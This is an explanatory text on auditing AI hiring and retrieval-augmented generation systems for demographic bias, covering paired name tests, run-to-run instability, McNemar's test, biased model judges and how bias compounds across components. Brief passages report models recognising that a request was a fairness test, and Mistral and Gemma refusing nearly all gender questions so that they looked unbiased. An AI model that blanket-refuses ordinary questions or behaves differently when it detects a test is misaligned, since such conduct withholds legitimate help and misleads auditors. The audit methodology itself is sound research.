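Paired tests work best with many real applications, including many near the cut-offs, where a small shift can change the outcome. Testing a thousand résumés in two versions each is better than testing a hundred résumés under ten pairs of names, because outcomes for versions of the same résumé tend to change together, which gives less independent evidence.

Names from both groups must also appear on the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) nearly got this wrong in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. In one part of their audit, names that signal a Black applicant were on weaker applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

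Names are the usual signal of race and gender because they appear on every résumé and are easy to change. But they also carry other information, such as class and cultural background, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions by AI agents, measured what four models infer from a name alone. All four recognised the intended race every time. One model also judged 93% of the Black-coded names to be lower in social status, while another judged none of them to be. No model judged any White-coded name to be lower in status. Swapping names can therefore change perceived class along with perceived race, and the size of this effect depends on the model.

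Separating the effect of race from that of perceived status requires a different set of names, which vary in race but not in perceived status. A firm that only wants to know whether applicants with certain names do worse can skip this, but should describe its result as an effect of names. It should also use several names per group, in case one has an unusual association. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two for this reason. Vohra and Ravikiran used five for each combination of race and gender and still list the small number as a limitation.

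An explicit label such as "female applicant" is unambiguous, but real résumés rarely contain one. A model may ignore the label and still respond to a name, a postcode or a writing style, so Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that finding no bias with labels does not rule out bias from these indirect cues. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender in several ways, including pronouns, first names and phrases such as "male Director", and reported each result separately.

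### Edits that change more than the attribute

Changing an attribute in an input also changes the wording, which can itself affect a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence and left the gender unchanged, the rate was 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

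A fair control should change about as much text as the edit being tested. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to one question about treatment in 6% of cases when Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of a patient description, and in 14% when they reworded 60%. They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice, using rewordings matched to the length of each edit as controls. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond that of rewording. All five tested edits that made the language more expressive, and none involved gender. The study used only 100 patient descriptions, and some rewordings may have changed the meaning, which would make real effects harder to detect.

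Yang and colleagues did find a gender bias when they applied the same method to biographies of professors and nurses. Rewriting a biography to be about a woman consistently lowered Qwen3-32B's probability of answering "professor", but usually not by enough to change the answer. The gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. A tester who can see scores or probabilities should therefore record them along with the decisions.

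If every original résumé belongs to a man and every edited copy to a woman, any awkwardness introduced by the editing will count against women. Starting with equal numbers of men's and women's résumés largely cancels out this effect. Automatic edits also need checking. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to filter out edits that changed more than the intended attribute, but some odd combinations remained, such as an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

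### Running the complete system

The test should use the same prompts, cut-offs and model settings as the live system. In the hiring pipeline, the embedder keeps the 400 closest résumés out of 1,000, so one applicant's result depends on the others. The tester should submit Daniel's résumé with 999 others, then replace it with Danielle's and leave the 999 unchanged. Submitting both at once would make them compete with each other. If the tester stores the results for the other 999, only the changed résumé needs new model calls, unless its rank changes who else gets through.

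If a system compares candidates side by side, the tester should also vary their order. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked five current models to rank four candidates, those listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

Putting both versions of an application into one request can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also ranked all the identical applications equal, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so these ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. When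 the applications differed in quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. Sending each version separately, as the hiring pipeline normally would, avoids revealing the test in this way.

### Repeating identical inputs

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same application can receive different decisions on different runs. The tester needs to know how often this happens before attributing a changed decision to the change of name.

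Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 patient descriptions through the agent ten times each and compared every pair of runs. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons, a rate they call the *instability floor*. It ranged from 2.2% for transfer to intensive care to 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the models' size and supplier did not predict it. A floor measured on one system or decision therefore does not reliably predict the floor for another.

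Testers can easily mistake instability for bias. In an earlier trial, Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the patient's description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and 6 of 24 decisions changed. But 5 of 24 had also changed when they repeated the original description. They later found that some prompts in the original runs had different wording, which invalidated part of the comparison.

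Setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero reduces the problem but may not remove it. Three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer became fully consistent, but one used through a supplier's service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Also, if the live system uses a higher temperature, a test at zero examines a different system. A name that moves an applicant's chance of acceptance from 49% to 51% makes little difference in the live system, but at temperature zero it could turn a certain rejection into a certain acceptance.

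Taking the majority decision of five runs reduced the main model's floor by 39%, but it also changes the system being tested, unless the firm uses majority votes itself. Repeating the test takes a moderate number of model calls (800 for ten runs of the 16 descriptions). Some published audits still don't do it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports results from a single run and warns that nobody should rely on them, including for legal purposes, until repeated trials have been run.

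### Testing the direction of the flips

A *flip* is a pair whose two versions receive different decisions. Suppose the hiring firm tests 1,000 pairs. In 60 pairs, only the man's version gets an interview, and in 30, only the woman's does. Both versions get the same decision in the other 910, so the interview rate is 3 percentage points higher for the men's versions, or (60 − 30)/1,000.

*McNemar's test* checks whether chance could plausibly explain the imbalance. If the name has no effect, each flip is as likely to favour the man as the woman, like the toss of a coin. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is:

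χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900/90 = 10

If the name had no effect, the probability of a statistic of 10 or more, called the *p-value*, would be about 0.002. The 95% margin of error for the gap is about 1.9 points either way, so the test gives good evidence of a bias but only a rough estimate of its size.

The table compares this result with two others.

| Pairs | Flips favouring men | Flips favouring women | Gap | p-value |
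|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 3 points | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 155 | 145 | 1 point | 0.56 |
| 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 points | 0.51 |

The second system has more than three times as many flips as the first but little sign of favouring anyone. In the third row, the gap is the same as in the first, but nine flips are too few to distinguish it from chance. (For numbers this small, the p-value comes from an exact calculation of coin tosses.)

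The total number of flips misleads because random variation produces most of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, with one run of each version, the expected rate for a given case is:

expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + δ²

Here δ is how much the attribute changes the probability of acceptance. The formula squares δ, so a shift of 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the flip rate.

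A borderline applicant might have a 50% chance of an interview under either a man's or a woman's name. The two versions will then get different decisions half the time, with 25% of pairs favouring each name. If the man's chance rises to 60%, 30% of pairs will favour the man (0.6 × 0.5) and 20% the woman (0.4 × 0.5). The total is still 50%, because decisions on the man's version also become slightly more consistent, which exactly offsets the flips added by the bias. The man now has a considerable advantage, but it shows only in the direction of the flips.

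In the firm's test, 9% of pairs flipped, and twice as many flips favoured men as women. If identical résumés flipped 8.7% of the time, comparing only the totals would make it seem that names hardly matter. The repeated runs are still useful for understanding individual cases and deciding how many pairs to test. For example, a tester needs about 289 pairs to expect 25 flips from an unbiased system that flips 8.7% of the time.

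McNemar's test can also miss a bias. If the system favours men for technical posts and women for administrative ones, the flips may cancel out. Testing each type of job separately would reveal this, but it would require more pairs and more comparisons.

### Testing many attributes

With enough tests, some will appear significant by chance. If a tester checks 20 attributes that have no effect and treats any p-value below 0.05 as significant, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

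The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. The firm's p-value of about 0.002 passes if it tested 20 attributes, where the threshold is 0.0025, but fails if it tested 50, where the threshold is 0.001. The tester must therefore count every attribute tested, including those that showed nothing. Arcuschin and colleagues used this correction for attributes that a language model had proposed. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when the applications mentioned a minority religion. Over 2,500 applications, the p-value was about one in a million, which would pass even after correcting for thousands of tests.

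The *Benjamini-Hochberg* correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, rather than the chance of even one. Vohra and Ravikiran applied it to 36 comparisons of names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none remained significant. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval ran from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other.

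This interval excludes shifts as large as those Arcuschin and colleagues found for race, but the results don't necessarily conflict. The later audit tested newer models and had only 12 basic applications for each type of decision, far fewer than the earlier one. If few of the 12 were borderline, changing the name would rarely have changed a decision.

A negative result is informative only if the test could have detected a bias large enough to matter. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this partly by planting artificial differences of known size. Their hiring rankings were precise enough to rule out a racial penalty as large as one that an earlier study reported in charitable aid, but their lending and triage rankings were not.

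### Swapping one component at a time

After finding a bias in the whole system, the firm can replace one component, keep everything else fixed and run the same pairs again. Suppose it swaps the embedder for one from another supplier, and the flips change from 60 against 30 to 45 against 40. The gap falls from 3 points to 0.5, which suggests that the first embedder contributed to the bias.

If the firm treats the two runs as independent, the 2.5-point reduction has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so chance could explain it. Because both runs used the same pairs, the firm can estimate the reduction more precisely by comparing the results pair by pair. Even with that comparison, finding the source of a bias usually takes more data than detecting it.

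A replacement may also differ in ways unrelated to bias. Two entailment models can assign different probabilities to the same inputs, so a cut-off of 0.80 might pass 200 résumés with one and 120 with the other. The firm should adjust the cut-off so that about the same number pass. It should also repeat identical inputs after each swap, since the new component's outputs may vary more or less from run to run. Replacing all three components in turn requires three more full tests, plus the cost of buying and connecting the alternatives.

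### Demographic cues in a retrieval system

Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) tested retrieval and the final answer separately in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They made 21 versions of each of 100 short texts by adding a different demographic description each time, which gave 2,100 pairs of an original and a modified text. For each original and modified text, an embedder retrieved the four most similar comments from a collection of online discussions. A language model then received the text and the comments and classified the text's sentiment.

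At the retrieval stage, they counted a failure when the number of toxic comments among the four changed. This happened in 599 pairs, or 28.5%. End to end, a failure was a change in the sentiment label. The same retriever supplied three different language models, so the study in effect swapped one component:

| Language model | End-to-end failures |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.0% |
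| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B | 33.0% |

Since the retriever was the same, the large differences must come from the language models. These differences may reflect how each model responds to demographic descriptions, or how stable its answers are. The study doesn't report how often the labels changed when the same input was repeated. The models ran at a low temperature, which reduces random variation but doesn't eliminate it.

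Random variation is a less likely explanation at the retrieval stage, because the software performed an exact search that should return the same comments for the same text. The extra words in the modified texts are a more serious problem there. Adding a neutral description of similar length might also have changed which comments the embedder found, and the study did not test this. The study also counted failures without checking whether they favoured any group. The results show that both stages are sensitive to added demographic text, but not that either treats one group worse than another.

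Oliveira and colleagues conclude that race is the main source of bias, because descriptions of race caused 47% of the retrieval failures. But race may have made up almost half of the tests. The study took its texts from an earlier framework, for which Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, list 21 demographic groups, ten of them racial. If Oliveira and colleagues used the same list, race accounted for 48% of the tests and 47% of the failures, so descriptions of race were no more likely than average to cause a failure. Sexual orientation would be overrepresented, with 24% of the tests and 29% of the failures.

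They also propose that retrieval bias causes most of the final failures, because the four categories rank in the same order at both stages. But the number of tests in each category could produce much of that pattern. They could have tested their explanation by giving the language model the original comments with the modified text and counting how many failures remained.

### Biased judges and text-quality scores

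An interview decision is easy to compare, but many systems produce a summary, a letter or a written assessment. Testers often use another model to score such texts, and that model may have its own bias. Suppose a system writes equally good assessments of men and women, but the scoring model rates the women's assessments 0.2 points lower. The tester would blame the system for a bias it doesn't have. If the system did write worse assessments of women, and the scoring model overrated them by the same amount, the two biases would cancel and the tester would find no difference.

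BERTScore, a common measure of text quality, uses a language model to compare a text with a reference that a person has approved. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tested it and similar measures with paired sentences. One reference was "The manager has more money than the attendant since the manager is more senior". The paired sentences replaced the second "the manager" with "he" or "she". The choice of pronoun should not affect the score, but BERTScore gave the version with "he" 71.0 and the version with "she" 44.4, on a scale where 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest scores in the dataset.

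Swapping the gender changed the scores of five measures based on language models by 7 to 21 points on average. The scores of five older measures, which mostly count shared words or letter sequences, changed by less than 1.3 points. The older measures did worse on age and social class, where the edits changed more words that also appeared in the reference. These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so, like total flips, they show how sensitive a measure is but not which group it favours.

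How a measure used its language model affected its bias more than which model it used. BLEURT, which learns to predict human ratings, had the highest average bias, possibly because the ratings added bias. Choosing a different underlying model may therefore not be enough to make a measure suitable for an audit.

Language models that act as judges have a wider range of biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12, including gender and race, and found even strong judges susceptible to several. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels giving an author's age changed judges' verdicts systematically, while gender labels had almost no effect. Education labels changed up to 74% of one judge's verdicts on creative writing. A judge that passes a test for gender bias may therefore still be unsuitable for comparing other groups.

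To check the judge for bias, a tester can run it on pairs of texts that differ only in a name and apply McNemar's test to its verdicts. Removing names and pronouns before judging also helps, although other clues may remain. If the judge is biased on the attribute under test, human reviewers who can't see the attribute should score at least a sample of the texts.

### Checking one judge with another

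Another possible remedy is a second model that reviews the judge's reasoning and gives the final verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues tested this in *Chain-of-Models* (2026), with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They added misleading cues to exam questions with known answers: claims that most people preferred an option (bandwagon), claims that experts preferred it (authority), irrelevant details (distraction) or the user's own opinion (sycophancy). The table shows the share of correct answers with no reviewer and with three of the five reviewers they tried.

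| Cue | No reviewer | GPT-4o | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 0.830 | 0.887 | 0.575 | 0.400 |
| Authority | 0.665 | 0.828 | 0.715 | 0.500 |
| Distraction | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.805 |
| Sycophancy | 0.655 | 0.640 | 0.890 | 0.715 |

Kimi-K2.5 resisted most of these cues well when it answered alone, but as a reviewer it reduced accuracy on three of the four types. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a reviewer for each type of cue, using half of the questions to choose and the other half to test. This raised average accuracy to 0.884, compared with 0.824 when GPT-4o reviewed everything and 0.805 with no reviewer. All of the gain over GPT-4o came from using GLM-5 as the reviewer for sycophancy.

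The method assumes the auditor already knows which bias is present, but auditors often don't. The experiment also used only one main judge and 50 questions for each combination of cue and subject, without confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues recommend a reviewer from a different model family, but their same-family comparison used a smaller Qwen model as the first judge, so it doesn't isolate the effect of family.

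None of the four cues concerns a demographic group, so the results don't show that a reviewer would correct a judge's bias about gender or race. Unlike an exam question, a written assessment of a job applicant has no answer key to show when the reviewer has made things worse. The judge and reviewer may also have learned the same stereotype, even if they come from different suppliers, and the reviewer would then approve the judge's biased verdict. A firm that adds a reviewer should therefore run the paired test on the two models together.

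## Why the bias of the parts does not give the bias of the whole

Suppose a firm screens applicants in two stages, and each stage passes 50% of the men and 40% of the women who reach it. At each stage, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Overall, 25% of the men and 16% of the women pass both stages. That ratio is 0.64, so the whole process fails the rule even though each stage satisfies it. A third stage with the same pass rates would lower the ratio to 0.51.

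When a system selects people in stages, the ratios between the groups' pass rates multiply, so small shortfalls for the same group compound into a large one. Shortfalls for different groups can cancel. If the first stage passed 50% of the men and 40% of the women, and the second passed 40% of the remaining men and 50% of the remaining women, 20% of each group would get through.

Equal pass rates at every stage do not guarantee an equal result either. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and each of two stages, tested on all the applicants, passes 50% of the men and 50% of the women. Both stages pass the same 250 men, so half of the men get through. For the women, the two decisions are independent, so a woman who passes the first stage has a 50% chance of passing the second, and only a quarter of the women get through. This could happen if both models responded to the same phrases in men's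 résumés but to different details in women's.

For each group, the share that passes both stages is:

share passing both = r₁ · r₂ + c

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two stages' pass rates on all applicants, and c is the covariance of the two decisions, which measures how much they tend to agree. For the men, c is 0.25, and for the women it is 0. If the two stages never passed the same woman, c would be −0.25 and no women would get through. Two pass rates of 50% can therefore give any overall rate from 0% to 50%. Neither supplier can report c, because it depends on both models' decisions about the same people.

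The result of a bias test also depends on which people it uses. The second stage treats men and women equally when tested on all applicants, but it passes 100% of the men and 50% of the women who reach it.

### Fair parts in an unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved general results of this kind. They mostly use *individual fairness*, which requires similar people to have similar chances. If p_u and p_v are two people's chances of a favourable decision, and D(u, v) is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the two differ in ways relevant to the task, then a classifier is fair when, for every pair of people:

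|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

Somebody has to supply D, which Dwork and Ilvento call the main practical barrier to using the definition.

Now run the same fair classifier twice on each person, with independent chances. The gap between two people becomes one of the following:

both decisions must be favourable: (p_u − p_v) · (p_u + p_v)

one favourable decision is enough: (p_u − p_v) · (2 − p_u − p_v)

When the system requires both decisions to be favourable, the gap between two people's chances grows if those chances add up to more than 1. For example, chances of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.81 and 0.64, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.17. When one favourable decision is enough, the gap grows if the chances add up to less than 1. In an example from the paper, two students have chances of 0.5 and 0.01 at each of two colleges. Their chances of getting into at least one are 0.75 and about 0.02, so the gap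 grows from 0.49 to 0.73. If the original gap was the largest that D allowed, the combined system is unfair even though each college is fair.

By this standard, the firm in the first example does not have a new problem. The difference between men and women shrinks from 10 percentage points at each stage to 9 overall, while the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.64. Whether combining components makes a bias worse can therefore depend on whether the auditor compares differences or ratios.

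Components can also be fair by different standards. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten equally qualified students whom a university has admitted. Two can pay the tuition, five need help with a quarter of it, and three need all of it. The aid office gives everyone the same chance of a full award, but the two students who can pay will attend with or without one. Equally able students therefore have unequal chances of attending, even though the admissions office compares students on ability and the aid office treats them all alike. In the hiring pipeline, the embedder compares résumés by how close they are to the advertisement, and the entailment model compares them by whether they prove each requirement, neither of which is the same as being able to do the job.

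Unfairness can even come from a component with a different purpose. Suppose two people are equally suited to a post, and an employer tries to show each of them its advertisement with probability 0.5. A grocery service bids for the same space with probability 0.6 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, and outbids the employer whenever it bids. The first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. An audit of the employer's targeting alone would find no difference.

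Components that look unfair alone can also form a fair system, for example when two opposite biases cancel. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components are not a safe basis for judging the whole system fair or unfair.

### Group averages as a misleading signal

Measures that compare groups have a further weakness, because two groups with the same average can get different results once a system combines decisions. In the table, everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of passing a stage. Half of the second group are certain to pass, and the other half have a 50% chance.

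| Group | Pass one stage | Pass at least one of two | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 75% | 75% | 93.75% | 56.25% |
| Half at 100%, half at 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 62.5% |

Dwork and Ilvento use the first two columns to show that a gap between groups can be a false alarm. When one pass is enough, the groups differ by 6.25 points, although every individual's chance has moved closer to everyone else's. In the last column, they apply the same chances to a pipeline, where the second group has the advantage. Its members' chances vary more, so those who pass the first stage are more likely to pass the second than those who do so in the first group. The men in the opening example are the extreme case, with half certain to pass both stages and half certain to fail both.

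Comparing group averages can also miss unfairness. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a household-goods advertiser bids heavily for new mothers, so an employer's advertisement reaches too few women. The employer raises its bids for all women until the average matches that of men. If half of the qualified women are new mothers and the employer loses every auction for them, it can still reach 50% of qualified women by reaching all the rest. A gender test would then show equal rates for men and women, even though no new mother sees the advertisement. The employer may not be allowed to collect the information that would reveal this.

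### When fair parts do make a fair whole

Fairness carries over when later steps depend only on an earlier, fair output. If a fair classifier labels programmers as having high, medium or low skill, and invitations depend only on that label, similar people still have similar chances of being invited. The hiring pipeline doesn't meet this condition because all three models take the résumé as input, including the candidate's name.

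Dwork and Ilvento proved that, when one favourable decision is enough, adding another fair classifier is safe if the existing system and the new classifier each give everyone at least a 50% chance of acceptance. Swapping acceptance and rejection shows that adding a fair stage to a pipeline is safe if the existing stages together, and the new stage, each give everyone at most a 50% chance of acceptance. Both rules assume that the decisions are independent and that everyone uses the same D. They also limit only the difference between people's chances, not the ratio, so a pipeline can satisfy the second rule and still fail the four-fifths rule.

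Parity between equally qualified members of different groups carries over to the combined system if each classifier gives everyone with the same qualification the same chance. This condition is much stronger than equal average chances across groups, and a model whose output depends on the wording of a résumé will rarely meet it.

Some arrangements need a change of procedure to be fair. When two tasks compete for one advertising space, the platform can choose a task at random and then run only that task's classifier. In the grocery example, choosing each task half the time gives both people a 25% chance of seeing the job advertisement. But the space is empty more often, because the first person's chance of seeing either advertisement falls from 80% to 55%. When a firm has a fixed number of places, considering applicants in order of arrival favours people who heard about the job early. Dwork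 and Ilvento proved that a fair classifier stays fair if the firm shuffles the applicants and runs the classifier on each in turn until the places are full, accepting everyone left if there are only enough applicants to fill the remaining places.

Many recommender systems multiply scores instead of applying cut-offs in sequence. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, give an example with four books, which a shop ranks by the probability of a click times the expected rating after a click:

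| Score | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

When the books are ranked by either score alone, the two by white authors come second and third, and the other group's books come first and last. The paper counts this as equal exposure. When the books are ranked by the product of the two scores, the two by white authors take the top two places, because multiplication favours books with two middling scores over books with one high score and one low one.

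Wang and colleagues also proved that this cannot happen if the two groups have the same median log score on each component, and the log scores and their sums are distributed symmetrically within each group. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Because means add up, and the median equals the mean in a symmetric distribution, the groups must also have the same median for the whole. The books don't meet the condition because the two groups have the same median click score (0.25) but different median log click scores.

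Wang and colleagues found that results in practice were better than the worst case. On several datasets, including one from a large working recommender, improving the fairness of each component separately mostly made the whole system fair, though improving any single component was not enough. Work on individual components can therefore be worthwhile. However, this evidence comes from recommenders that multiply scores, and only a test of the whole system showed that the work had succeeded.

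### Retrieval-augmented generation as a measured case

Proofs show what can happen when components combine, but not how large the effects are in real systems. The best measurements so far are of retrieval-augmented generation. In their retrieval study, Oliveira and colleagues counted changed outputs but did not record whom the changes favoured. The studies below measure the direction of the bias.

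In an early analysis, *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) changed the parts of RAG systems one at a time. The systems had to decide which of two Wikipedia articles, one about a man and one about a woman, was relevant to a topic. The choice of retriever affected fairness most. Replacing an embedder with a larger version of the same model moved the answers towards men, as did replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the 70-billion-parameter version. Components that compress the retrieved text or decide whether to retrieve anything had little effect overall. The study gave no rule for predicting the combined effect of two components.

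Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, looked for such a rule by putting every component on the same scale. They wrote questions that either a man or a woman could correctly answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and political questions with one liberal and one conservative answer. The score is:

b = (1/|S|) Σ (b₁(s) − b₂(s))

S is the set of answers or retrieved documents. For each item s, b₁ is 1 if it concerns a woman or a conservative view, and b₂ is 1 if it concerns a man or a liberal view. Each is otherwise 0. A score of −1 means that every item concerns men or liberal views, and +1 means that every item concerns women or conservative views.

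The researchers scored the language model without giving it any documents, the embedder by the top document it retrieved for each question, and the complete system by its final answers. The embedder's score includes any bias in the document collection, because the embedder can only retrieve documents from that collection.

| System | Language model | Embedder | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gender | −0.52 | −0.25 | −0.62 |
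| Llama 3.1 70B, gender | −0.61 | −0.25 | −0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, political | −0.85 | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, political | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.25 |

With Llama 8B, the combined system favoured men more than either component did, but its political bias was much smaller than the language model's. With Llama 70B, gender bias fell slightly. Adding or averaging the two component scores does not predict the last column.

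The embedder's political score is the least certain of these numbers. A language model classified the documents, and on a small sample it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

### Why the balancing embedder is itself biased

Kim and colleagues then trained 120 versions of a small embedder, 60 for each kind of bias, to favour documents about women or with conservative views to different degrees. They connected 20 versions of each kind to six language models, making 240 systems. As the embedder's bias increased, the system's bias rose along a nearly straight line:

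R = s · E + L + ε

R is the system's bias, E is the embedder's bias, and L is the language model's bias. The *sensitivity* s is how much of a change in the embedder's bias reaches the answers, and ε covers everything else, such as the quality and relevance of the documents.

The system is balanced when R is 0, so the embedder's bias must be:

E = −(L + ε) / s

For gender with Llama 8B, where negative scores favour men and positive scores favour women, the original embedder scored −0.25 and the system −0.62. The system was balanced when the embedder scored 0.38. A straight line through these two points has a slope of 0.62/0.63, or about 0.98, and gives a system score of about −0.37 when the embedder scores 0. A neutral embedder would therefore leave a system that still clearly favours men. An auditor who tested only the embedder that scored 0.38 would report a bias, but replacing it with a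 neutral one would make the system more biased.

The same calculation shows that ε is more than noise. For gender, L + ε is −0.37, while L alone is −0.52. For politics, the balancing embedder scored 0.40, which gives a slope of about 0.60 and an L + ε of −0.24, compared with −0.85 for L alone. Giving the model a document to read changed its political bias by about 0.6. Part of this change may come from the prompt, which instructed the model to answer from the document when there was one. An owner therefore can't calculate the right correction from the supplier's bias score for the language model.

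No embedder can balance a system whose sensitivity is too low. If s were 0.2 and L + ε were −0.4, the embedder would need a score of 2, but the scale ends at 1. Kim and colleagues found a case like this in Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong liberal bias and barely responded to the documents' politics. But Mistral, with a political bias of −0.81, responded more than the nearly neutral Gemma models did, so a strong bias does not always go with low sensitivity.

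Where the correction worked, it did little harm to retrieval quality. On a standard test of whether the top result is relevant, the original embedder scored 0.526, the gender-balancing versions scored between 0.519 and 0.528, and the political ones scored between 0.481 and 0.526. An embedder with 109 million parameters could offset the bias of a language model with 405 billion. Choosing at random among the top few documents did not help, because most of them leaned the same way.

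### Several documents and their order

Most real systems retrieve more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation by giving each position in the list its own weight:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L + ε

The researchers kept documents about each group in separate collections and chose at random which collection filled each position in the list, instead of training embedders. If a position has a 75% chance of holding a document about a woman, its bias is 2 × 0.75 − 1, or 0.5. They varied these chances for four language models and for lists of two, three and five documents, then estimated the weights.

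The equation predicted political bias well for combinations that were not used to estimate it, with R² between 0.90 and 0.99. For gender, it worked equally well with two documents but less well with five, where R² fell to 0.40 for Gemma. The first documents had the most weight in Llama for both kinds of bias, while later ones had more weight in Qwen for gender. With five documents, some weights for gender were negative, so placing a document about a woman in one of those positions made the answers slightly more male. The equation adds up a separate effect for each document, but the negative weights suggest that the documents interact.

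The order of the documents given to a system can by itself change the system's bias. Wu and colleagues gave a system two correct documents, one for the man and one for the woman, and changed only which came first. The share of correct answers that named only the woman minus the share that named only the man was −0.133 with the man's document first and −0.009 with the woman's first. The system favoured men on average across the two orders, but putting the woman's document first almost cancelled this bias.

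Zhao and colleagues also measured the components separately, and their results show that a component's score can be unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B had a gender bias of only −0.073 without documents, compared with −0.52 in Kim and colleagues' test of the same model. Kim's test asked for any suitable name, while Zhao's offered a choice between a man and a woman. When Zhao and colleagues added a retriever with a gender bias of −0.8, the whole system also scored −0.8. Its political bias instead moved toward zero, from −0.72 without documents to −0.30 with one.

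Mistral had a perfect gender score of 0 because it refused all 220 questions. When given one document, it answered almost all of them, and its score became −0.782. Gemma refused 96.8% of the questions, and its score of −0.032 means that all of its roughly seven answers must have favoured men. A supplier could truthfully report almost no bias for either model, and the buyer would discover the bias only after connecting a retriever.

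### Whether a correction survives a change of parts

One objection to deliberately biasing one component to offset another is that the correction fits one combination of components and may fail when any of them changes. In Kim and colleagues' figures, the embedder that balances Llama 8B on politics scores 0.40, but Llama 405B needs one that scores only 0.04. Because Llama 405B has a sensitivity of about 1, upgrading from 8B to 405B with the same embedder would take the system from balanced to a conservative bias of about 0.36. For gender, the three Llama models need embedders scoring between 0.32 and 0.38, so the same upgrade would do little harm. An owner can't tell which situation applies without measuring the new combination.

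Small changes to the documents seem less dangerous than large ones. Kim and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of documents for each group, then varied the proportions. With the balancing embedder, the system stayed close to neutral after small changes, but larger changes steadily shifted its bias. With an embedder they had heavily biased, the relationship was no longer linear. They acknowledge that a new prompt or task could also change the system's sensitivity, and that they had no method for choosing the right embedder before deployment.

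Correcting the choice of documents is easier to repeat than retraining an embedder. Zhao and colleagues used their estimated weights to select the most relevant documents predicted to keep the bias within 0.1 of zero. The measured bias met that target in 17 of 24 combinations of model, kind of bias and number of documents. With Llama and two documents, gender bias went from −0.80 to 0.02. Three of the seven failures involved gender bias with five documents, and three others involved political bias with Gemma. Political weights estimated on one set of questions still reduced bias on another, which is some evidence that a correction can keep working when users ask different questions. But if the language model changes, the owner would have to estimate the weights again. That takes 36 settings for two documents, or 7,200 answers with 200 questions, and 243 settings for five documents.

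The method also made the documents less relevant when the collection had few about the group that needed more of them, and it works only if the owner can label documents by group. Kim et al. and Zhao et al. tested the linear rule only on a single pass from documents to answer, so it may not hold when language models exchange text repeatedly.

Opposite biases on different subjects can cancel out and give an overall score of zero, so the system's owner should check each subject separately before accepting a correction.

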